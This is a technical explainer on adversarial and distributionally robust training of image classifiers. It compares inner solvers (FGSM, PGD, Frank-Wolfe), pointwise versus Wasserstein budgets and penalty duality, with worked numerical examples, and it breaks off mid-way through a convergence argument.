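# Comparing inner solvers and adversarial budgets in distributionally robust training

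## How training against worst-case inputs works

Distributionally robust training fits a machine-learning model to the worst data distribution close to the training data, whereas ordinary training fits it to the training data alone. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture's pixel values and output a label such as "horse" or "ship". The idea comes partly from robust optimisation, the mathematics of planning for the least favourable case, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s. It also comes from adversarial examples, a practical failure of neural networks.

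### Ordinary training and where it fails

A classifier learns from pairs of an input x and its correct label y. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on one pair. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss over the n training examples:

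minimise over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

Training adjusts a model's parameters by gradient descent. For each small batch of examples, the software computes how the loss would change with each parameter, then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it. An attacker can run the same calculation with respect to an image's pixels instead of the parameters to find small changes to the image that would raise the loss.

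*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs designed to force a machine-learning system into error. Usually the attacker starts with an image that the model classifies correctly and changes the pixels so little that a person would still give it the same label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known case, in which the classifier GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, but labelled it a gibbon after a change of about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It correctly classified 99.2% of unaltered test digits but only 6.4% of digits altered by a simple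 one-step attack.

### The min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues put the worst case into the training objective itself. Let S be the set of changes δ that an attacker may make to an input. Training then becomes

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E stands for the average over the data. The maximum sits inside the minimum, so training has two loops. The inner loop works on inputs and the outer loop on model parameters. One update goes as follows:

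1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. Hold θ fixed and, for each example, search S for the change that raises the loss most.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the altered inputs, and take an ordinary descent step.

The procedure in step 2 is the inner solver. Researchers often call it the "adversary", though during training it is only optimisation code that the model's own developer runs.

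Changing θ in step 3 also changes the worst δ, so the step does not obviously lower the worst-case loss. For smooth losses, Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient at a true inner maximum gives a descent direction for the whole min-max problem. Mądry and colleagues point out that these conditions do not hold in their case, because their networks contain units with kinks, where the gradient jumps, and the search finds only approximate maxima. The worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

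The formulation is attractive because it comes with a guarantee. If the inner maximum is small enough for an example, no permitted change to that example can fool the network. But the guarantee depends on the true maximum, and a solver that stops short of it returns a smaller value. Robustness on the training examples also may not carry over to unseen ones, which Staib and Jegelka give as one of their reasons for studying whole distributions in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*.

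### Measuring the size of a change

The set S needs a measure of distance, and most work uses one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Take an image of four grey pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and values (0.20, 0.50, 0.50, 0.80), and consider two ways of altering it:

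| Change δ | Altered image | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.03, −0.03, +0.03, −0.03) | (0.23, 0.47, 0.53, 0.77) | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| (+0.06, 0, 0, 0) | (0.26, 0.50, 0.50, 0.80) | 0.06 | 0.06 |

An ℓ2 limit of 0.06 permits both changes, but an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03 permits only the one spread over all four pixels. The gap between the norms grows with image size. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values, and changing each by 0.031 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

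That figure of 0.031 is 8/255, the most common ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10. An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the limit allows eight steps up or down, about 3% of the full range. Goodfellow and colleagues had a strict argument that a classifier has no reason to react to changes smaller than one step, because the file format discards them. That argument doesn't cover changes of eight steps, and the case for allowing them rests on human judgement. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, took its limits from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same after any change within the limit. It uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Its ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which a change of 8/255 to every value would far exceed. Work on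 MNIST often allows an ℓ∞ change of 0.3, because the digits are close to pure black and white and people can still read them after such a change.

Later measurements support the choice only in part. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compared images attacked at 8/255 with harmless edits. On a standard score of perceptual difference, the attacked images averaged 0.067, against 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and 0.006 for resaving as a high-quality JPEG. The attack was visible on close inspection in a minority of images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR-10 images on which an attack had fooled their best network. They estimated from this small study that people would also reach only about 90% on attacked data, because roughly one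 attacked image in ten no longer fits its original label. A perfect score at 8/255 is therefore probably not a sensible target.

### The simplest inner solver

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which handles the inner problem in one step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and ε is the ℓ∞ limit. The method keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

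Suppose the gradient at the four-pixel image above is (2, −1, 0.5, −3) and the limit is 0.03. FGSM then produces the change in the first row of the table. If the loss were linear in the pixels, it would rise by 0.03 × (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 3) = 0.195, and no other change within the limit could raise it more, since every pixel already contributes as much as it can. Large images are so vulnerable because this rise grows with the number of pixels while the ℓ∞ norm of the change stays at ε. With n pixels and an average gradient size of m, the rise is ε × m × n.

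For logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact worst case. In a deep network, the gradient can change direction as the pixels change, so the gradient at the starting point can be a poor guide over the full distance. Multi-step solvers recompute the gradient at each step. The two main families, projected gradient descent (PGD) and Frank-Wolfe, differ in how they keep the result within the limit.

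FGSM requires little enough computation to run inside every training update. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM loss, and its error rate on FGSM images was 17.9%, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network without such training. According to *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), this was the first adversarial training method, and training against PGD has since become the standard. The 17.9% result is limited because the same one-step method generated both the adversarial training images and the test images.

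### The Wasserstein distance and its two uses

A norm measures how far one input has moved. Researchers use the Wasserstein distance, from optimal transport theory, to measure how far a whole data distribution has moved. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) describes that theory as comparing distributions by working out how mass should move. If each distribution is a pile of earth with a total mass of 1, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where the work depends on how much earth moves and how far.

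Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, write it as

W(P, Q) = inf over M in Π(P, Q) of E_M[ c(Z, Z′) ]

The function c(z, z′) is the cost of moving a unit of mass from z to z′. Each M is a coupling, or transport plan, for how much mass to move from each point in P to each point in Q. Π(P, Q) is the set of all plans that turn P exactly into Q, and "inf" denotes the lowest cost among them.

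For example, suppose P has half its mass at 0 and half at 1 on a line, Q has half at 0 and half at 3, and the cost is the distance travelled. One plan leaves the mass at 0 in place and moves the other half from 1 to 3, at a cost of ½ × 2 = 1. Another moves the mass at 0 to 3 and the mass at 1 to 0, at a cost of ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2. The distance between P and Q is the lowest cost of any plan, which here is 1. Staib and Jegelka use a family of such distances, W_p, which raises each distance travelled to the power p, averages the results, and then takes the p-th root. In the example, W₂ is √2, about 1.41. As p grows, the value approaches 2, the length of the longest move.

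Papers on robust training apply this formula to two different objects, often under the same name.

Sinha and colleagues treat each training image as a small mass at a point in the space of all possible images, and c measures the distance between two images, for instance by the squared ℓ2 norm. The Wasserstein ball contains every data distribution within a set transport cost of the training data, and training minimises the average loss under the worst of these distributions. The limit applies to the average cost, so the images share a budget, and one may move a long way if others stay put. Because the problem with an arbitrary limit is intractable for deep networks, Sinha and colleagues replace the limit with a penalty proportional to the transport cost.

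Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, apply the formula inside a single image. They scale the pixel values to sum to 1 and treat brightness as the mass. The transport cost depends on how far brightness moves across the image, and a radius of 0.1 corresponds to moving 10% of the brightness by one pixel. This Wasserstein ball permits quite different changes from an ℓ∞ limit, as Wong and colleagues illustrate with a six-pixel image. Shifting the image one pixel to the right has a low transport cost, even though it changes some pixels by the maximum possible amount. Turning the whole image slightly greyer is a small change in the ℓ∞ norm but has a high transport cost, because brightness has to move halfway across the image.

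In this second setting, each image has its own limit, independent of the other images. Wong and colleagues therefore use a pointwise budget, with an unusual measure of distance, and they contrast it with the distributional approach of Sinha and colleagues. Radii from the two settings can't be compared.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and weak attacks

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy, as Croce and colleagues define it, is the share it classifies correctly under every permitted change. No one can try every change, and when a norm limits the changes, computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for single-layer networks and impractical for large ones. Researchers therefore run an attack, which applies an inner solver to a trained model, and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly.

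The count can only err in one direction. Suppose that a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and that harmful changes exist for 400 of those. The true robust accuracy is 50%. An attack that finds 250 of the 400 leaves 650 images standing, and the paper reports 65%. Every measured value is thus an upper bound on the true one, and a weaker attack gives a more flattering number. (Certification methods supply lower bounds, but these are often far too pessimistic.)

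Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was less accurate against attacks that searched more thoroughly, even with the perturbation limit fixed at 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean inputs, 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

The error can be much larger. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against FGSM and tested it after every pass through the data. Within a single pass, its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, while it still classified FGSM images correctly. Closer tracking of the same collapse showed robust accuracy rising to 86% under a three-step attack. This was partly because the attack took steps of 2/255, so it could move a pixel by at most 6/255 from its starting point, but the main cause was gradient masking. Harmful changes to the image still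 existed, but the gradient near the image no longer pointed towards them. Researchers call the collapse catastrophic overfitting, and *SORA* (2026) describes it as more common in one-step training than in multi-step training.

Some published defences have also been tested with attacks that were too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a check for this problem. The check slightly modifies a network so that every test input is certain to have an adversarial example, then runs the attack on the modified network. An attack that fails there is too weak to trust. The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed the check. For this reason, public rankings use a fixed set of strong attacks such as AutoAttack, and a robust accuracy means little unless it is reported with the attack and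 the perturbation limit.

Anyone who trains a classifier against worst-case inputs has to choose an inner solver, a budget for the changes it may make, and how much clean accuracy to give up. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images after ordinary training, about eight points more than after training against PGD. The choices affect one another because a weak solver leaves part of the budget unused. A method that seems to keep its clean accuracy may therefore have trained only on easier changes than its stated budget allows.

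## Theory: three ways to limit the adversary

Papers on robust training use three methods to limit how far the inner solver moves examples. A pointwise budget gives every example the same limit, ε. A shared budget limits only the average distance over the data set. With a penalty, the solver maximizes the loss minus a term that grows with distance, and there is no fixed limit.

A small example shows how the three limits differ. Take a data set of two inputs, A and B, and hold the model's parameters fixed. Moving an input in its worst direction raises its loss by 3 per unit of distance for A and by 1 per unit for B. Let ε be 1.

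### The formulas

Mądry and colleagues' min-max problem uses a pointwise budget. For n training examples, the worst-case loss is

(1/n) Σᵢ max over x̃ᵢ with d(x̃ᵢ, xᵢ) ≤ ε of L(θ, x̃ᵢ, yᵢ)

where d is the chosen distance, such as the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm of the change. Each example has its own maximum, and no example can use distance that another leaves over. In the two-input example, A and B both move by 1. Their losses rise by 3 and 1, so the average loss rises by 2.

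A shared budget of order p applies to the data distribution as a whole. Staib and Jegelka write the worst-case loss as

max over P with W_p(P, Pₙ) ≤ ε of E_P[L(θ, x, y)]

where Pₙ is the training data, treated as n equal masses. If every example moves as a whole to a single new point, the constraint amounts to a limit on the average p-th power of the distances:

(1/n) Σᵢ d(x̃ᵢ, xᵢ)^p ≤ ε^p

Only the inputs move. Sinha and colleagues keep the labels in place by giving any change of label an infinite cost.

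At order 2, the squared distances of A and B can add up to at most 2. The adversary raises the loss most by moving each point in proportion to its slope, so A moves by about 1.342 and B by about 0.447. The average loss rises by (3 × 1.342 + 0.447)/2, or about 2.236. At order 1, the limit of 2 applies to the sum of the unsquared distances. Moving A raises the loss three times as much per unit of distance as moving B, so the adversary moves only A, by 2, and the average loss rises by 3.

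The penalty method replaces the constraint with a price γ:

(1/n) Σᵢ max over x̃ᵢ of [ L(θ, x̃ᵢ, yᵢ) − γ c(x̃ᵢ, xᵢ) ]

The cost c is usually the squared ℓ2 distance. If an input with slope g moves by r, the bracket rises by gr − γr², which is largest at r = g/(2γ). A penalty of γ ≈ 1.118 therefore moves A by 1.342 and B by 0.447, the same distances as under the order-2 budget. Because the shared penalty determines how the budget is divided, the solver can treat each example separately, which suits training in small batches.

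### Why sharing makes the adversary stronger

Staib and Jegelka's Proposition 3.1 compares pointwise and shared budgets with the same ε and the same distance d. For fixed model parameters, any data distribution D and any p from 1 to ∞,

E_D[ max over x̃ with d(x̃, x) ≤ ε of L(θ, x̃, y) ] ≤ max over P with W_p(P, D) ≤ ε of E_P[L(θ, x, y)]

The two sides are equal at p = ∞. The proof builds a distribution that the shared budget allows and on which the loss is already as high as the pointwise adversary can make it:

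1. For each example, find the worst input within distance ε and call it T(x).
2. Move every example from x to T(x). The average loss on the resulting distribution is the left-hand side of the inequality.
3. Moving the data in this way is itself a transport plan. No example travels further than ε, so the average p-th power of the distance is at most ε^p. The Wasserstein distance uses the cheapest plan, so it can't exceed ε.
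4. The new distribution therefore lies inside the Wasserstein ball, and the maximum over the ball is at least as high as the loss on it.

When p = ∞, the Wasserstein distance is the longest distance any example moves. No example can move further than ε, so the shared budget gives the adversary no advantage over a separate limit of ε on each example.

Several other papers reach the same ordering. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) derives it for every p ≥ 1, though the equality at p = ∞ needs some technical conditions. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves it for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) works out conditions for the zero-one loss, which counts errors. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang,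 Yang and Gao, 2022) proves it for continuous costs and constructs a discontinuous cost for which it fails. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are continuous, so this exception doesn't affect ordinary image experiments.

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, show how large the difference is when ε is small. For p above 1, the worst-case loss rises by approximately

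ε × (E[ ‖∇ₓL‖^q ])^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The norm of the gradient is the one that matches the distance: ℓ1 if the budget limits the ℓ∞ norm, and ℓ2 if it limits the ℓ2 norm. At p = ∞, q is 1 and the formula gives the plain average of the gradient norms. At p = 2, it gives their root mean square, in which large gradients count for more. In the two-input example the losses are straight lines, so the formula is exact:

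| Budget with ε = 1 | Move of A | Move of B | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, or shared with p = ∞ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| Shared, p = 10 | 1.044 | 0.924 | 2.029 |
| Shared, p = 3 | 1.188 | 0.686 | 2.125 |
| Shared, p = 2 | 1.342 | 0.447 | 2.236 |
| Shared, p = 1 | 2.000 | 0.000 | 3.000 |

At p = 1, only the steepest slope of the loss matters. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives a general upper bound for this case, which is the ordinary average loss plus ε times the steepest slope anywhere. The adversary in the example reaches that bound.

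A shared budget can also permit large changes to individual images. CIFAR-10 pixel values run from 0 to 1, so replacing an image with any other moves it an ℓ∞ distance of at most 1, about 32 times the usual ε of 8/255. If all other images stay unchanged, an order-1 budget lets the adversary replace about one image in 32 with any other image, and an order-2 budget about one in 1,016. A replaced image keeps its old label whatever it now shows, so the argument that a limit of 8/255 preserves the true label doesn't carry over to a shared budget.

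On the other hand, a shared budget can give a guarantee on unseen data. Suppose that the true data distribution lies within a Wasserstein distance ε₁ of the training set. Staib and Jegelka point out that a model's worst-case loss on the true distribution under a pointwise budget of ε₂ is then no higher than its worst-case loss on the training set under a shared budget of ε₁ + ε₂. This follows from the triangle inequality and Proposition 3.1. For images, ε₁ is probably large. Any transport plan has to move each new photograph at least as far as the nearest training photograph, and two different photographs are rarely within 8/255 of each other at every pixel.

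"Stronger" in Proposition 3.1 refers to whichever loss the adversary maximises. An adversary that maximises errors uses its budget differently from one that maximises cross-entropy. As Bai and colleagues explain, it can push images near the decision boundary across it with small changes, leave misclassified images alone, and use the rest of the budget on images further away. The choice of loss can also reverse a comparison between models, so a lower worst-case loss does not guarantee higher robust accuracy. For example, suppose model 1 gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 50.1% on every input within the adversary's reach. It makes no errors, and its average cross-entropy is 0.691. Model 2 gives the correct label 49.9% on 99 inputs out of 100 and nearly 100% on the last. Its cross-entropy is lower, at about 0.688, but it is wrong 99% of the time. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025),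 in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that such reversals can occur at every p from 1 to ∞.

### When the worst distribution splits an example

So far each example has moved as a whole. The Wasserstein ball also contains distributions that split an example's mass between two places, and the worst distribution sometimes has this form.

To see why, suppose the adversary maximizes the error rate in the two-input example. The model misclassifies A once A has moved by 1, and B once B has moved by 2. An order-1 budget with ε = 1 again allows a total distance of 2. Moving A by 1 leaves a distance of 1, half of what is required to misclassify B. The adversary can still move half of B's mass by 2 and leave the rest in place. The error rate is then 75%, compared with 50% if B has to move as a whole.

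Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, show that if a worst distribution exists, there is one that splits at most one example. Given a list of possible destinations, the adversary solves a linear program to choose how much of each example's mass to send to each destination. These amounts must satisfy n equations, one for the mass of each example, and one shared budget constraint. A linear program with n + 1 such constraints has an optimal solution with at most n + 1 non-zero amounts. Each example has at least one, so at most one example can have two. Le and colleagues turn this linear program into an attack on trained classifiers.

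The split example carries only 1/n of the mass, so splitting hardly matters in a large data set. On 10,000 test images, it can change the error rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. Staib and Jegelka give a similar bound for smoother losses. If the loss changes by at most K per unit of distance and no example moves further than R, banning splits lowers the worst-case loss by at most KR/n. Splitting is unnecessary if the loss is concave in the input, which includes the straight-line losses of the original example.

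The bound is only useful if R stays moderate. Gao and Kleywegt describe a case where it doesn't. All the data are at 0, the budget ε has order 1, and the loss is zero up to some point a and then rises with slope 1. If the adversary moves a share η of the mass a distance of ε/η, the average loss is ε − aη. Moving a smaller share farther always gives a higher loss, so no worst distribution exists. For images, the fixed range of pixel values prevents this.

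### How a limit becomes a penalty

The order-2 budget and the penalty led to the same moves in the two-input example. Duality is the general result behind this. Let V(ρ) be the highest average loss that the adversary can reach when the average transport cost is at most ρ. Then, for ρ > 0,

V(ρ) = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + (1/n) Σᵢ max over x̃ᵢ of [ L(θ, x̃ᵢ, yᵢ) − γ c(x̃ᵢ, xᵢ) ] }

Gao and Kleywegt proved this for Wasserstein distances of every finite order by constructing distributions that come arbitrarily close to the worst one. Zhang and colleagues later found a much shorter proof that uses only the shape of V as a function of ρ.

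V can't fall as ρ grows, because a larger limit permits everything that a smaller one does. It is also concave, so each unit increase in ρ raises V by no more than the one before. Suppose two distributions have costs ρ₀ and ρ₁. A half-and-half mixture has a cost of at most the average of the two, and its loss is the average of their losses. V at the midpoint is therefore at least the average of V at the two ends. The argument works for neural networks, even though their loss is not concave in the pixels, because a mixture can split an example's probability between two versions of it.

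A concave curve lies on or below its tangents and touches one at each point. For a fixed γ, the expression in braces is the tangent to V with slope γ, and V(ρ) is the lowest value these tangents take at ρ. The minimizing penalty γ is therefore the slope of V at ρ, which is the rate at which the loss rises as the permitted cost increases.

With squared distance as the cost, the loss in the two-input example rises by √(5ρ). The slope of this curve at ρ = 1 is √5/2, which is the 1.118 found earlier. At γ = 1.118, the maxima in the formula average 1.118 and γρ adds another 1.118, for a total of 2.236. Other values of γ give higher totals, such as 2.625 for γ = 2. Every γ therefore yields a valid upper bound on the worst-case loss, though not always the best one. Sinha and colleagues use these bounds to certify trained models, with an added term for sampling error.

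### The achieved budget

A developer who trains with a penalty chooses γ and finds out afterwards how far the inputs moved. If x̃ᵢ* is the input that the penalised adversary chooses for example i, the achieved budget is

ρ̂(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ c(x̃ᵢ*, xᵢ)

In the two-input example, γ = 1.118 gives (1.342² + 0.447²)/2 = 1. Sinha and colleagues show that if the penalised adversary solves its problem exactly, the distribution it finds is the worst one for a limit of exactly ρ̂.

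Finding the γ that gives a chosen limit is much harder. The achieved budget in the example is 5/(4γ²), but the 5 comes from the slopes of the loss, which nobody knows in advance for a neural network. Staib and Jegelka note that no closed formula gives the penalty for a chosen ε. The slopes also change during training. If both halve, the same γ moves each input only half as far, and the achieved budget falls from 1 to 0.25. A fixed penalty therefore allows smaller changes as the model becomes less sensitive, while a fixed ε allows the same changes throughout.

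The duality formula could be used to avoid this by fixing ρ and minimising over γ along with the model's parameters. Sinha and colleagues did not prescribe ρ because their guarantees for the inner search require a large enough γ. For their comparisons on handwritten digits, they measured the ρ that the penalty method had reached and set the limits of the other methods to match.

If each example has to move as a whole, no penalty can produce certain budgets. In the version of the example that counts errors, suppose the cost is plain distance. Above γ = 1, neither input moves. Between 0.5 and 1, only A moves, at an average cost of 0.5. Below 0.5, both move, at an average cost of 1.5. A limit of 1 falls between these two averages, and the adversary can meet it only by setting γ to exactly 0.5 and splitting B. With thousands of examples such gaps are usually tiny, but the achieved budget can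 still jump if many examples cross the decision boundary at about the same value of γ.

### Comparing budgets across papers

Papers also differ in whether the number they publish limits a distance or a cost. As *Distributionally Robust Optimization* explains, the p-th power of W_p equals the transport cost when c is the p-th power of the distance. A limit of ε on W_p is therefore equivalent to a limit of ε^p on the cost. For squared distance, the cost limit is ρ = ε². The difference isn't visible in the two-input example because the square of 1 is 1. RobustBench uses an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, which corresponds to a squared-distance cost of 0.25. Mistaking that cost for a distance would halve the adversary's distance limit.

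Even after the conversion, adversaries with equal budgets can raise the loss by different amounts. Suppose a penalty method achieves ρ̂ = 1 in the two-input example and a researcher gives a pointwise method the matching limit of ε = 1. The penalised adversary raises the average loss by 2.236 and the pointwise one by 2. The pointwise method would need a limit about 12% larger to match the penalised one. The gap depends on how much the slope of the loss varies across examples. If all slopes are equal, there is no gap. If one input in a hundred has a slope of 10 and the others have a slope of 0.1, the order-2 adversary raises the average loss about five times as much as the pointwise adversary with the same ε.

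## Theory: projected gradient and Frank-Wolfe under a fixed limit

A fixed limit determines which changes an adversary may make, but no practical method finds the worst one exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent (PGD) and Frank-Wolfe both search for the worst change by using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which they recompute at every step.

### Projected gradient descent

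For one example with a pointwise budget, let S be the set of permitted changes and δₖ the change after k steps. PGD computes

δₖ₊₁ = Π( δₖ + α ∇L(x + δₖ) )

where α is the step size and Π returns the nearest permitted point in straight-line distance. (The solver climbs the loss here. The word "descent" comes from problems in which the aim is to lower a function.) For an ℓ2 limit, Π shrinks a change that is too long until its length is ε. For an ℓ∞ limit, it cuts off each pixel's change at ε or −ε.

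In an example with a two-value input, the ℓ2 limit is 1, the search starts at the origin and the gradient there is (3, 4). The gradient has length 5, so the unit gradient is (0.6, 0.8). A step of 2 in that direction reaches (1.2, 1.6), which is outside the ball, so the projection moves it back to (0.6, 0.8). A step of 0.5 reaches (0.3, 0.4), which is inside the ball, so the projection leaves it unchanged.

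Implementations usually normalise the gradient in this way, because its raw length can be tiny where the model is confident. For an ℓ∞ limit, Mądry and colleagues keep only the signs:

δₖ₊₁ = Π( δₖ + α sign(∇L(x + δₖ)) )

Strictly speaking, this method differs from the PGD in optimisation textbooks. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes the method as steepest ascent under the ℓ∞ norm.

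K steps of size α can move a pixel by at most Kα, so a search with small steps may never reach the limit. With very large steps, the search keeps overshooting and jumps between distant parts of S. *Understanding Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training* (Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, 2021) uses α = 2.5ε/K, which is 2/255 for ten steps at a limit of 8/255. The steps add up to 2.5 times the limit, which is enough to cross the whole permitted range from any starting point.

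### Frank-Wolfe

Frank-Wolfe first finds the permitted change that would be best if the loss were linear, then moves part of the way towards it:

sₖ = the s in S that maximises ⟨s, ∇L(x + δₖ)⟩

δₖ₊₁ = δₖ + γₖ (sₖ − δₖ), with γₖ between 0 and 1

The angle brackets stand for the sum of the products of matching entries. The new change lies on the straight line between δₖ and sₖ, which are both permitted changes. Norm balls are convex, so every point on that line is also permitted, and the new change needs no projection.

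In the two-value example, the best point for the gradient (3, 4) is (0.6, 0.8), so a Frank-Wolfe half step (γ = 0.5) reaches (0.3, 0.4). If the gradient at each method's new point then points along the first axis, PGD moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (2.6, 0.8) and projects to (0.96, 0.29), which is again on the boundary. Frank-Wolfe moves halfway from (0.3, 0.4) to (1, 0) and reaches (0.65, 0.20), which has a length of only 0.68.

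Chen and colleagues call PGD the more "aggressive" method and Frank-Wolfe the more "conservative" one for this reason. They see smaller changes as an advantage because they want an attack that is hard to notice. Smaller changes can be a drawback in training, because if the loss keeps rising up to the boundary, an adversary that stops at 0.68 leaves about a third of its budget unused.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, moving every pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign maximizes a linear loss, and this is what the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does. A full first step, with γ = 1, makes the same move and is therefore identical to FGSM. Most practical versions start with this step. For example, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts set γₖ = c/(c + k) for some c of at least 1, which equals 1 at k = 0.

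The final Frank-Wolfe change to the image is ε times a weighted average of the sign patterns from each step. With c = 2 and three steps, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. If a pixel's gradient is positive at every step, its final change is ε. If the gradient is positive twice and then negative, the final change is ε(1/6 + 1/3 − 1/2) = 0. With those same signs, three signed PGD steps of 2.5ε/3 from the original image would bring the pixel's change to 0.83ε, then to ε after clipping, then back to 0.17ε.

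The ℓ2 length of a Frank-Wolfe change therefore reflects how much the gradient signs flipped during the search. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the length is at most ε√d, where d is the number of pixel values, and it reaches this maximum only if no sign ever flips. If the solver takes two equally weighted steps and half the signs flip between them, half the pixel values end up unchanged and the length is √½, or about 71%, of the maximum. In Tsiligkaridis and Roberts's tests on CIFAR-10, the changes came close to the maximum length on adversarially trained networks but not on ordinarily trained ones. On the adversarially trained networks, the gradient signs hardly changed during the search, and the opening FGSM step was already close to the final change.

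### The cost of a step

PGD and Frank-Wolfe each need one forward and one backward pass through the network per step, to compute the gradient. A K-step solver therefore takes K such passes before the training loop can update the model's parameters. What remains is the projection or the linear step, and its cost depends on the norm. The table applies both operations to the two-value example with a limit of 1:

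| Norm | Best permitted point for the gradient (3, 4) | Nearest permitted point to (1.2, 1.6) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (sum of absolute changes) | (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| ℓ2 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| ℓ∞ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025), in *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, note that the linear step has a closed formula for all three norms, while the projection has one only for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Under an ℓ1 limit, the linear step puts the whole budget on the pixel with the largest gradient. The projection has to find the amount, here 0.9, to subtract from each value so that the remainders sum to 1. With thousands of pixels, many values reach zero during the subtraction, so finding that amount takes a separate search.

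For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits, the projection takes only a few operations per pixel, which is negligible next to a pass through the network, so avoiding it saves almost no time. Under an ℓ1 limit, Korotkova and Katrutsa report that ten steps on a small CIFAR-10 network took 1.3 seconds per image with PGD and 0.013 seconds with Frank-Wolfe. Most of this hundredfold gap probably comes from the implementation. FGSM has no ℓ1 projection, yet one step took 0.15 seconds, about 120 times as long as one Frank-Wolfe step. On a much larger network, PGD was slightly faster than Frank-Wolfe over ten steps.

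A general result does favour the linear step. *High-precision linear minimization is no slower than projection* (2025) proves that, on any closed and bounded convex set, one projection and one multiplication are enough to solve the linear problem to high precision. The method projects a point far out along the gradient. In the ℓ1 row, projecting (3, 4) itself already gives the linear solution, (0, 1). Frank-Wolfe steps are therefore fast wherever projection is fast, and on some sets only the linear step is fast.

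Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1, so Chen and colleagues clip the image after each step. Clipping never moves a pixel further from its original value, so the distance limit still holds.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Because the loss of a network is not concave in the input, neither solver comes with a guarantee of finding the highest loss. The theorems concern stationary points, where no small permitted move raises the loss to first order. The Frank-Wolfe gap measures how far a change δ is from this condition:

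G(δ) = max over s in S of ⟨s − δ, ∇L(x + δ)⟩

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at stationary points. Frank-Wolfe computes it while choosing sₖ, with no extra work. Under an ℓ∞ limit it equals ε‖∇L‖₁ − ⟨δ, ∇L⟩, where ‖∇L‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. For the earlier four-pixel image with δ = 0, gradient (2, −1, 0.5, −3) and a limit of 0.03, the gap is 0.195. If the gradient becomes (2, −1, 0.5, 1) after the FGSM step, the gap is 0.06, all of it from the fourth pixel, whose change is −0.03 but should now be +0.03.

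The gap can also be used to check PGD. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) attacked a CIFAR-10 network with ten PGD steps and sorted the resulting images by gap. Images with smaller gaps had higher losses, and the network classified fewer of them correctly.

Lacoste-Julien (2016), in *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives*, proved how quickly the gap shrinks. The argument is short:

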